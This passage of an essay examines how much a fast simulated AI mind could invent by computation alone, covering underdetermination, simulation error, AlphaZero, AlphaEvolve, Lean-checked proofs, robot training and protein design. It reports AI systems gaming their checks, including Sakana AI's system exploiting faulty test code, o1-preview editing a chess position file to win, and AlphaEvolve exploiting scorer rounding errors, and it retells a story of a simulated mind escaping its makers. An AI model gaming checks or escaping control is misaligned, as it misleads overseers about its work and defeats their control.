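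Geiger and Marsden could apply their result to other gold because gold atoms are alike even in ways nobody has discovered. Roush argues that such an inference depends on the samples being of the same kind, not merely on their being made of similar material. The kind can also be manufactured. A magazine can test four tyres and recommend the model without knowing the rubber's secret recipe, because the factory makes every tyre the same way.

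Roush's argument is the most directly relevant to the proposal. She says a simulation can be as good as an experiment when researchers know everything that affects the result. But a new invention is more likely than a familiar one to depend on something they don't know. Even when they do know enough, they may not realize it, and a real test is one way to find out.

Protein folding is an intermediate case. Researchers can't yet follow every atom of a protein as it folds, so they simulate the process. They have some confidence in the stages they can't see because the simulations reproduce things they can measure, such as folding rates and the final shape. Roush concludes that if the simulations ever become as trustworthy as experiments, it will be because experiments have confirmed them at every point. *Trustworthy simulations and their epistemic hierarchy* (2021) takes a similar view of particle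 physics. It sets out seven conditions a simulation must meet to stand in for an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, but still rejects the claim that simulation and measurement are on a par.

### How much can a mind learn from three frames?

Perhaps a fast enough mind would need very few experiments. Yudkowsky argued along these lines in "That Alien Message", a short story from 2008. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit a second, and in about seven weeks they deliver a picture of 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. Then nothing happens for ten years. The people, who are much more intelligent than we are, spend those years analysing the picture. By the third picture they have a fairly good theory of physics in the universe it came from.

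These people turn out to be living in a simulation that runs far faster than the world of its makers. They stand for an artificial mind, and they escape three days after the makers begin talking to them. Those three days last half a billion years inside the simulation. Yudkowsky's point was that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his observations. He wrote that a superintelligence watching webcam video of an apple falling would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

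Information theory gives this some support. One bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, but forty bits are enough to pick out one hypothesis from a trillion, and a single webcam picture contains millions of bits.

The difficulty is that many laws can fit the same data, which philosophers call underdetermination. Suppose the frames show an apple's height at 0, 1 and 2 time units, and that constant acceleration fits all three. Now add this term to the law:

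c · t · (t − 1) · (t − 2)

The added term is zero at all three times, so the new law fits the frames equally well for any value of c. At time 3, the term changes the predicted height by 6c. The mind could therefore learn c from a fourth frame, but not from a thousand years of thinking about the first three. It could prefer c = 0 because that makes the law simpler. Choosing the simpler law is often a good policy, but here it would be slightly wrong, because air resistance changes the apple's acceleration as it falls.

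The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied to Yudkowsky's claim. Two apples falling side by side attract each other, but too weakly to move visibly closer, so their fall can look like evidence that masses don't attract. If each apple weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 3 × 10^-12 newtons. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment with very heavy lead balls and shield it from draughts. Someone could watch apples through the webcam for years without getting that measurement.

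Other explanations would fit the video just as well. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with height, but over a one-metre drop the change is about one part in three million, far too small for a webcam to detect. At the end of his reply, titotal reveals that his own pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A mind in a simulated world would have the same problem, because it would be studying the program's physics.

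titotal reads the claim as saying that the mind would think general relativity fairly likely. Yudkowsky's wording can also mean that the theory would merely be on its list, and a powerful mind might well come up with it. But an engineer needs to know which theory on the list is true.

The story fits titotal's argument quite well. After ten years of brilliant analysis, the people still have two main theories, and they need the second picture to eliminate one. The third picture forces them to make major revisions to the other. Before they can build anything in their makers' world, they have to switch from a closed run to an open one by reading that world's physics papers and getting somebody there to mix chemicals for them.

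As titotal acknowledges, a real accelerated mind would start with far more than three frames. Old data can also contain evidence for laws nobody has thought of. In 1859, Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. The difference, by modern measurements, is 43 arcseconds a century, or about a hundredth of a degree. General relativity explained it in 1915. By the late 1880s, libraries already held the mathematics of curved space, the theory of electromagnetism and the results of an experiment that had failed to detect any change in the speed of light. A fast mind might have combined them to reach general relativity decades before Einstein did.

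The mind would still have faced a serious rival theory. Le Verrier thought an unseen planet, later named Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. The idea was sensible, since he had correctly predicted Neptune in 1846 from its effect on Uranus. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades and never confirmed a sighting. In 1919 they measured starlight bending around the Sun during an eclipse, and the result favoured Einstein's theory. The mind could have designed that test long before 1919, but somebody would still have had to photograph an eclipse.

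### More processing adds no information

A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes part of this argument exact. It uses mutual information, a measure in bits of how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be a fact about nature, Y everything loaded into a closed run at the start, and Z its output. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The proof is short. The information that Y and Z together contain about X can be split in two ways:

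I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The bar means "given that we already know". Once we know Y, the output adds no information about X, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; Y).

For example, suppose a membrane material is equally likely to survive in sea water or to dissolve. The only relevant evidence in the library is the result of one test that is right 90% of the time. That result provides 0.53 bits of information, and no amount of thinking can make the mind more than 90% sure. A second, independent test with the same accuracy raises the total to an average of 0.74 bits. If the two results agree, the mind can be almost 99% sure.

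The inequality doesn't stop a closed run from inventing things. Information theory treats the consequences of known facts as already known, as if reasoning took no effort. By that standard, Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem gave mathematicians no new information, because the theorem already followed from their axioms. The same goes for the strongest move in a chess position, or the best wing shape under the known laws of airflow. Finding these can take centuries of work, and the inequality doesn't limit how many a run can find.

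It also doesn't show how much people have overlooked in the library, which may be a great deal. It stops applying to an open run as soon as the operators enter a new measurement. If they can make only one measurement, the mind can help by choosing the one that would best distinguish between the remaining theories.

### An error of a tenth of an electronvolt

Even when a simulation's makers know all the relevant laws, they usually have to approximate them, and small errors can have large effects. Before two molecules can react, they need enough energy to get over a barrier, a bit like a ball that has to roll over a hill. Chemists often estimate the rate with the formula

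k = A · e^(−E / (k_B · T))

where E is the height of the barrier, T is the absolute temperature and A reflects how often the molecules get a chance to react. At room temperature (300 kelvin), k_B · T is 0.02585 electronvolts. If a simulation gets the barrier wrong by 0.1 electronvolts, the predicted rate is wrong by a factor of

e^(0.1 / 0.02585) ≈ 48

Suppose the AI mind uses density functional theory to calculate that chlorine will take ten years to ruin its new membrane. If the true energy barrier to the reaction is 0.1 electronvolts lower than calculated, the membrane will last about 11 weeks. Errors of this size are common in calculations that use this theory.

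The mind may be able to correct an error like this by itself. The equations of quantum mechanics are known, so it could recalculate the barrier with a more accurate method, although this can be extremely slow. But it can't correct for an impurity in the sea water that nobody has recorded, however accurately it solves the equations.

Errors also accumulate. Suppose a prediction depends on the sum of ten energies, each wrong by about 0.1 electronvolts in a random direction. Some of the errors cancel, so the total error is typically √10 times as large as one of them, or about 0.32 electronvolts. That is enough to make a rate wrong by a factor of about 200,000. If all ten are wrong in the same direction, perhaps because they come from the same approximation, the total error is about 1 electronvolt and the factor is about 6 × 10^16.

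A similar problem affects a series of inventions. Suppose each design has a 90% chance of working if everything it depends on works. The chance that the tenth works, when each depends on the one before, is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

If each invention builds on the one before and has a 90% chance of working when the earlier ones do, the chance that the fiftieth works is about 0.5%. On average, nine inventions work before the first failure, and without outside tests the mind keeps building on the failed one, unaware that anything is wrong. If the operators build and test each design before the mind goes on to the next, they need about 11 attempts on average to get ten that work.

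This is the worst case, because most inventions don't depend on every earlier one. A fault in the membrane would spoil the desalinator but not a new kind of bicycle. Careful engineers also leave safety margins, so a bridge may stand even if the steel is a tenth weaker than the simulation predicted, though ordinary margins don't cover a factor of 48.

### When a search rewards the simulator's mistakes

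Simulation errors do more harm when the mind searches through many designs, because the search favors designs that the errors make look better than they are. Suppose the mind compares 1,000 equally good catalysts, using a simulation with random errors of about 0.1 electronvolts in the reaction barrier. The catalyst that looks best will typically have a predicted barrier 0.32 electronvolts too low, so it will seem nearly 300,000 times as fast as it really is. With a million candidates, the error grows to about 0.49 electronvolts, and the best-looking catalyst will seem about 150 million times as fast as it really is.

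A faster mind can test more candidates, so it will find more extreme errors. The effect is smaller if the real differences between catalysts are much larger than the simulation's errors, because the top-ranked catalyst is then probably a good one.

Some simulation faults are much larger than random errors, and search programs have been finding them for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic et al., 2018) collects researchers' stories about this. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim. His program calculated their motion in small time steps, with a small error in each. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which made the errors add energy to the simulation and let the creatures swim at impossible speeds.

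Sims's program used the Euler method, which assumes that acceleration stays constant during each step. Beisbart and Norton use the same method to simulate a pendulum, and note that the total error shrinks roughly in proportion to the length of the step. With short enough steps, the error hardly matters for a pendulum, but a search program may still find a motion in which it has a large effect.

Another program in the collection was supposed to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. It put all the atoms at the same point, a case the energy formula didn't handle properly. Robert Feldt's program for stopping aircraft as they land used a braking force large enough to overflow the computer's number format and register as zero, which gave it a perfect score for a landing that would have killed the pilot.

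More recent systems can also exploit the software around a test. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced an AI system that rewrote programs for graphics chips and claimed that some ran 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users soon found that one of the supposedly fastest programs was slower than the original. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a fault in the checking code that let it avoid some of the tests for correct results. Spigler's society would have the same incentive to exploit faulty tests, since it is supposed to speed itself up by writing better algorithms.

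That same year, researchers at Palisade Research told language models to beat a strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that stored the position to give itself a winning game, and the chess program resigned, but these wins revealed nothing new about chess. A mind in a simulated laboratory might similarly edit a file of material properties unless the operators block its access to such files.

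Operators could also check each design in a second simulation that uses different methods. This would catch an overflow or an error caused by long time steps, unless the second program had the same fault. It would be less likely to reveal a gap in chemists' knowledge, because both programs would probably share it. People can spot a fault when the result is plainly absurd, as with Sims's swimmers. They would find it harder to spot one in a simulation of an unfamiliar catalyst, because the operators are hoping for surprising results.

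## What can be invented by computation alone?

Computation alone has produced superhuman chess play, faster software and proofs of famous conjectures. In all these fields, people know the rules exactly, and a program can often check whether an answer is right. Simulation errors that could ruin a catalyst or membrane design hardly arise in these fields, because a chess game on a computer, for example, follows the same rules as one on a board.

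### 20,000 years of chess in nine hours

DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017. The program started with the rules of chess and no examples of human play. Given a position, its neural network estimated who would win and which moves were promising. Before each move, AlphaZero used those estimates to guide a search of 800 steps, which usually found a better move than the network's first choice. It played games against itself in this way, then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the eventual winner. The better network improved the next searches, which gave it better moves to learn from.

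AlphaZero's training took nine hours and 44 million games of chess. At four hours a game, two people would need about 20,000 years of nonstop play to finish that many. DeepMind played the games on 5,000 chips, so each chip finished one about every four seconds. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs, and the finished version beat it by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws. DeepMind ran this match itself, and critics said the conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In a longer match under fairer conditions, published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. Volunteers rebuilt the method as a free program, Leela Chess Zero, which won a major computer championship in 2019.

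In an essay on AI as "artificial time", Rao suggests that machines can log historical experience at decades per week, or perhaps centuries per hour. By the count above, AlphaZero played about 2,200 years' worth of chess an hour. This count is generous because its early games were almost random and it needed far more games than a person does to become good.

People learned from AlphaZero's results. Strong players studied its games for new ideas, and in 2020 DeepMind and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik used it to explore nine variants of chess, including one without castling. Players might otherwise have needed decades to find out which rule changes lead to dull games. Kramnik and Viswanathan Anand played a match without castling in 2021. AlphaZero had to train again for each variant, but the programmers only had to change the rules in the simulator, which still represented the game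 exactly.

### Breeding programs with AlphaEvolve

Few problems come with an opponent to beat, but many have answers that a computer can score. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for programs with high scores. It works roughly like this:

1. A person writes a simple program for the problem, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scorer, which runs any candidate program and returns a number.
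2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs found so far and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt.
3. Language models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies most of the proposals, and a slower, more capable one supplies occasional better ideas.
4. The scorer runs each new program. AlphaEvolve stores the good ones, keeping some variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.
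5. The cycle repeats, often for thousands of proposals.

The diesel engine researchers in Wisconsin used much the same cycle, but their program made changes blindly. A language model can draw on a good deal of programming knowledge, so far more of its changes are worth testing.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, the grids of numbers that AI programs spend much of their time multiplying. The method taught in schools multiplies two 2-by-2 grids with eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Using his method twice over multiplies two 4-by-4 grids with

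7 × 7 = 49

multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a way with 48, which works for complex numbers as well as ordinary ones. Anybody can check it by multiplying out the formulas, and other mathematicians soon found a version that avoids complex numbers.

The saving grows for larger grids, because a program can divide them into 4-by-4 blocks again and again. For grids 4,096 numbers wide, six rounds of this need

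1 − (48/49)^6 ≈ 12%

fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. But methods of this kind need extra additions, and engineers design AI chips to do the ordinary method extremely quickly. The discovery seems to have had little practical use so far.

A less famous but more useful result is a short formula that AlphaEvolve wrote for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A bad assignment can leave a machine with plenty of free memory but no free processor. AlphaEvolve tested the formula in a simulator based on records of past workloads. The simulator wasn't exact, since nobody knows which jobs will arrive tomorrow, but tomorrow's jobs are usually similar to last month's. Google then put the formula into service and says that it recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average, though only Google can check that figure.

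Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The company reports that the program matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner extended the work to 67 problems and improved on several more records. They found that AlphaEvolve readily exploited weaknesses in their scorers, such as rounding errors, so they had to write the scorers very carefully.

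Another team used the method to study how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best way to divide a network into four groups. Checking each candidate by brute force took too long, so AlphaEvolve also evolved a checker that was up to 10,000 times faster. The faster checker might have contained mistakes, so the researchers confirmed the final results with the original, slow one. Operators of a fast-forward machine could do the same wherever they have a slow check they trust completely.

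### Porting Bun and speeding up training code

Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, and Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. In 2026, its developers used AI to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which they say took 11 days. A port is unusually easy to check because the old program already shows what the new one should do. Developers can run the same tests on both and have the AI fix whatever fails.

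Tests can still miss faults. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, then 1,000 randomly chosen tests will all miss it with a probability of

0.9999^1,000 ≈ 90%

Bun has many users, including Anthropic, whose coding tool Claude Code runs on it, so somebody would probably run into such a fault eventually. The port is a translation, and much less of an invention than the matrix formula, so it is good evidence that AI can compress months of routine engineering into days, but weaker evidence that it can design something nobody has thought of.

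Anthropic also gives each new Claude model the code for training a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Its best model made the code about 3 times as fast in the spring of 2025 and about 52 times as fast a year later. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The company chose the task and reported the scores itself, although timing the code and comparing outputs is enough to check any single answer.

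Engineers have worked for years on the code for training large models, so it has less waste left to remove than the code in this task. A 52-fold gain here therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its large models 52 times faster. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve made one important routine in the training of Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%, so the routine must have taken up only about 5% of that time. Spigler's simulated society would speed itself up through improvements of this kind, but each one would be harder to find than the last unless the society also got better at finding them.

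### Sixty-eight problems, $300 each

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had found existing papers that answered them, The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported. Less than a year later, other models were producing new proofs, but outsiders had little idea how often they failed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra and put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried or what the failures cost.

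Epoch AI therefore built a test in which every failure counts. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing more than 1,200 Erdős problems, chose 68 open ones that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

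Each attempt is a small closed run. The model has no network access, but it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers written up to 2022 and programs for algebra and for checking proofs (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The model gets 72 hours of working time and $300 worth of computing. This is close to the simplest version of the fast-forward proposal, in which a mind only thinks.

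GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It found a counterexample to one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. Four other models solved none. All 68 attempts together cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution.

Epoch AI then gave the same model more attempts and larger budgets. It solved five problems at least once, but the computing cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The model solved one conjecture in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each time, and two others in only one attempt out of three. It solved none of the remaining problems in another 172 attempts, mostly two to five per problem. Extra time helped with a few problems that were barely within the model's ability and made no visible difference to the rest.

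The score may understate what the model can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on an important earlier theorem that nobody had yet translated into Lean.

Progress has been quick since the first run. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, and many of the solutions came in a single release from OpenAI.

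### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, in International Business Times, reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. By OpenAI's account, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and a mathematician might spend longer than that reading it.

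Errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in two others. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the more than half that had not been checked in Lean.

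72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim as saying that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had spared him some technical complications in his own work. But experts had not yet checked the proof, and Kim wasn't sure that anybody understood it. If he builds on it and it turns out to be wrong, his own results may fail too.

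Some of these systems may also have drawn on other people's unpublished work. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. It said its model took 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denied the allegations. If they are true, the 88 hours leave out the human work that made the solution possible.

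### A proof 17 million lines long

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns an infinite sum and has deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge said he had directed the work towards a promising approach, and that Claude often outpaced him. The proof was therefore a collaboration between a person and a program.

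He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. At one line per second, a person reading for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to get through it. Computers checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
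2. Dozens of people ran the code on their own computers without errors.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written independently and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The fourth check guards against faults in the checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models helped people find many bugs in Lean's kernel and similar programs during 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked, but he built a new checker that comes with its own proof of correctness. His checker was one of those that accepted Alpöge's proof.

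This is far stronger evidence than Sakana AI had for its chip programs. But the certificate covers only the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version, on which many other theorems depend.

### Why the check has to be so strict

An AI system can propose millions of answers, most of them wrong, so even a good check may not be good enough. Let p be the share of proposals that are right and f the share of wrong ones that the check accepts by mistake. If the check always accepts right answers, the share of accepted answers that really are right is

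p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

Ordinary peer review works well because mathematicians usually submit only proofs they believe. If nine submissions in ten are right and referees miss one wrong proof in ten, about 99% of the accepted papers are right. But if only one proposal in a million is right, a check that wrongly accepts just one bad proposal in a hundred will leave only about one right proposal in every 10,000 accepted. For most accepted proposals to be right, the check must accept fewer than one in a million of the wrong ones.

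The check also has to be fast. If it takes one second, a single processor can check a million proposals in 12 days. An expert who spent a day on each would need more than 2,700 years. Chess programs, Lean and tests of running speed come close to meeting both requirements, while a panel of experts meets neither.

Progress is easier when answers that fall short still get a useful score. A program that saves 0.5% of Google's computing can be a starting point for one that saves 0.7%, and AlphaZero could learn even from the games it lost. Lean only accepts or rejects a complete proof, so a model trying to solve an Erdős problem has to find its own signs of progress, for example by proving smaller claims first.

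### Correct answers to the wrong question

An automatic check applies only to the exact statement someone gives the computer. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, but mathematicians studying the paper would be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

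In October, OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical structure. After a committee of physicists released the Lean code, Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI had proved a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes unless further results accompany it. His objection doesn't depend on finding an error in the code, because a checker can only confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, and people have to decide whether it is the theorem they wanted.

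Some parts of research have no automatic check. Bloom used his own judgement to choose problems worth solving, and Epoch AI describes that choice as subjective. No program can reliably measure whether a new definition will be useful or an explanation will help other researchers. The same difficulty affected the AI-written research papers that the original authors rejected. Language models can grade such work, but a search would then select for high grades from the model.

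Other results pass every check but don't lead to technology. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians had long used it as an assumption, so the proof mostly makes existing results more secure. Many physicists care little whether Yang–Mills theory exists in the mathematical sense, because its predictions already match experiments.

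Even in computing, an invention's usefulness can depend on the size of the problem. OpenAI also claims to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how slowly computers must solve certain hard problems. If the disproof holds, faster methods may exist, but they may be too slow at the sizes people care about. In an extreme case, the matrix multiplication methods with the best theoretical speed overtake ordinary ones only for matrices too big for any computer to store.

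## What happens when an invention from a computer must work in matter?

A molecule designed on a computer still has to be made and tested, whereas a mathematical proof is finished once it has been checked. Designs that work in simulation often work less well in reality, or fail altogether, because the simulation gets something wrong or leaves it out. Engineers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. The gap is now small for some robots, but it is so large for new medicines that nobody would give a drug to the public based on a simulation alone.

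### A robot hand with 13,000 years of practice

The best-known remedy in robotics is domain randomisation, which means training a program across many varied simulations. Nobody can measure the exact friction between a robot's fingertips and a plastic cube, so engineers vary the simulated friction from one attempt to the next, say between half and twice their best guess. They do the same with the cube's weight, the delay in the motors and the lighting. A program that works in thousands of slightly different simulations will probably work in the real world, as long as the real world isn't too different from them.

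*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used this method on a five-fingered robot hand. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn. A neural network had to learn, only in simulation, to turn them with one hand without dropping the cube.

The researchers also automated how much the simulation varied. Training started in one simulated world, where the cube might be exactly 57 millimetres wide. The software regularly tested the hand on cubes at the edge of the permitted range, then widened the range a little if the hand did well or narrowed it if the hand did badly. Friction, gravity and many other properties varied in the same way, so the problems became harder as the hand improved. Over several months, the hand accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice, 130 times as much as OpenAI's earlier hand, Dactyl.

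The extra variation made a large difference. When people set the ranges, the real hand averaged about two moves before it dropped the cube or got stuck. With the longest automatic training, it averaged 27. A full solution of a hard scramble took 43 moves, counting those that only turn the whole cube over. The hand completed it in two attempts out of ten and got halfway in six. In these tests, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the full solution.

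If every move is equally risky, a 20% chance of completing 43 moves means that the chance of completing each one is

0.2^(1/43) ≈ 96%

So the hand was quite reliable at single moves, but a small gap on each move added up to a large one over the whole task.

The hand also coped with some disturbances that nobody had simulated. It kept going when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied two of its fingers together or prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. The network had a memory, and Akkaya and colleagues found signs that it used the first few moves to adapt to the particular hand and cube. A glove acts much like a change in friction, which the network had been trained to handle. A disturbance unlike anything in its training would probably have been harder to cope with.

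### Drones and humanoids

Robots trained in simulation have since become much better at some tasks. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions of the Drone Champions League on a course in Abu Dhabi, flying at up to 96 km/h. It saw the course through one camera, and a neural network trained in simulation controlled its motors directly.

Humanoid robots are harder to simulate because their feet keep hitting the ground. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia trained one to copy the leaps and spins of famous athletes. They first trained it in simulation, then recorded what the real robot did, and used the recordings to train a second network that corrected the simulator. If s is the robot's current position and motion, a the command to its motors and f the simulator, the network learned a correction Δa for which

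f(s, a + Δa) ≈ the real robot's next position and motion

The researchers then trained the robot further in the corrected simulator, and it copied the movements more accurately in reality. This is a small-scale open run, and the physical trials were the hard part, because the motors overheated and two of the robots were damaged.

Later that year, another team that included Nvidia researchers trained a humanoid robot to walk between tables and pick up and put down objects, using its own camera. Without any training in the real world, it managed up to 54 rounds in a row.

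It helps that these simulators use laws of motion that are centuries old, but the robots can also detect and correct their own mistakes many times a second. If the floor is slightly more slippery than the simulated one, a humanoid can shift its weight before it falls. Few inventions can correct themselves this way. A crystal, for example, can't adjust itself if its designer got its energy slightly wrong.

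### A protein 500 million years away

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Their order determines how the protein folds and what it does. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025) used a model called ESM3 to design a new green fluorescent protein. Natural versions make some jellyfish and corals glow, and biologists attach them to other proteins to see where those proteins go inside a cell.

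ESM3 learned from billions of natural proteins. During training, the software hid parts of each protein's sequence, shape and function, and the model had to fill them in. To design a protein, it starts with nearly everything hidden and fills in the gaps a few at a time. The new protein has 229 amino acids, so there were

20^229 ≈ 10^298

possible sequences, and nearly all of them would do nothing useful. The researchers gave the model the positions of a few amino acids at the core of a natural fluorescent protein and let it propose the rest.

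*ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale's announcement of its model, reports that the company's scientists made and tested 96 designs in a first experiment. *Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure*, a paper on a competing method, reports that the same experiment produced about 17 fluorescent proteins out of 88. The totals may differ because the other eight samples were included for comparison. One of the 17, B8, was unlike any fluorescent protein in nature. It was 50 times dimmer than natural ones and took a week to develop its glow, while they take less than a day.

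The scientists then had ESM3 start from B8 and propose another 96 designs. Several of these were about as bright as natural proteins, and the company named the brightest esmGFP. It differs from its closest natural relative at 96 of its 229 positions.

The figure of 500 million years comes from this difference. Proteins in separate species slowly become less alike as mutations accumulate, and biologists can estimate from fossils and family trees when two species last shared an ancestor. Natural fluorescent proteins that are about 58% identical belong to species that separated hundreds of millions of years ago. The figure is therefore roughly how long evolution would take to produce this much difference at its usual pace, even if no such evolution took place.

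ESM3 did not simulate that history. It contains no jellyfish, predators or generations that live and die. esmGFP has no ancestors, and EvolutionaryScale calls it paradoxical to trace the ancestry of a protein that no organism evolved. Evolution was also not directed toward esmGFP, or toward changing fluorescent proteins as quickly as possible. ESM3 was trained on billions of proteins that had already survived natural selection, so it drew on the results of a very long series of real experiments without repeating them.

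It is more informative to compare esmGFP with the work of other protein designers, whose methods had produced working fluorescent proteins that differed from natural ones at up to about 20% of positions. esmGFP differs at 42%. This is a considerable advance, but it doesn't show how long people would have needed to reach the same point without ESM3.

The scientists had to see B8 glow in the first experiment before they could build on it in the second. A glow is also easy to test for. Anyone can shine blue light on a sample and see whether it glows green, and other laboratories can order the DNA for both B8 and esmGFP to check. Testing whether an enzyme breaks down plastic takes more work, and testing whether one is safe in the human body takes much more.

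Whole viruses are a harder test than single proteins. Researchers at the Arc Institute used a model to write about 700,000 candidate genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to TechRadar's *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus* (2026), the researchers synthesised 285 of these genomes, and 16 (about 6%) produced working viruses.

A later model, from the company Radical Numerics, changed only the part of an existing phage that grips the bacterium. About 70% of its designs with 11 to 15 changes worked, compared with 5% when the changes were random. Small changes to something that already works are evidently much easier to predict than a whole new organism. In October 2026, the company announced that a patient with a drug-resistant infection had received its phages, but it hasn't disclosed the outcome.

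### Who discovered the ART system?

Anthropic had its model Claude search real DNA for something new. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, the company credited Claude with the discovery and said that its scientists had given only high-level direction.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes the work in more detail. The agents searched 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, a total of more than two years of agent time. They found over 200,000 of these enzymes, chose about 3,500 to examine and narrowed those to 20.

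One agent noticed that a virus that infects bacteria has a long series of repeated DNA segments next to its gene for such an enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

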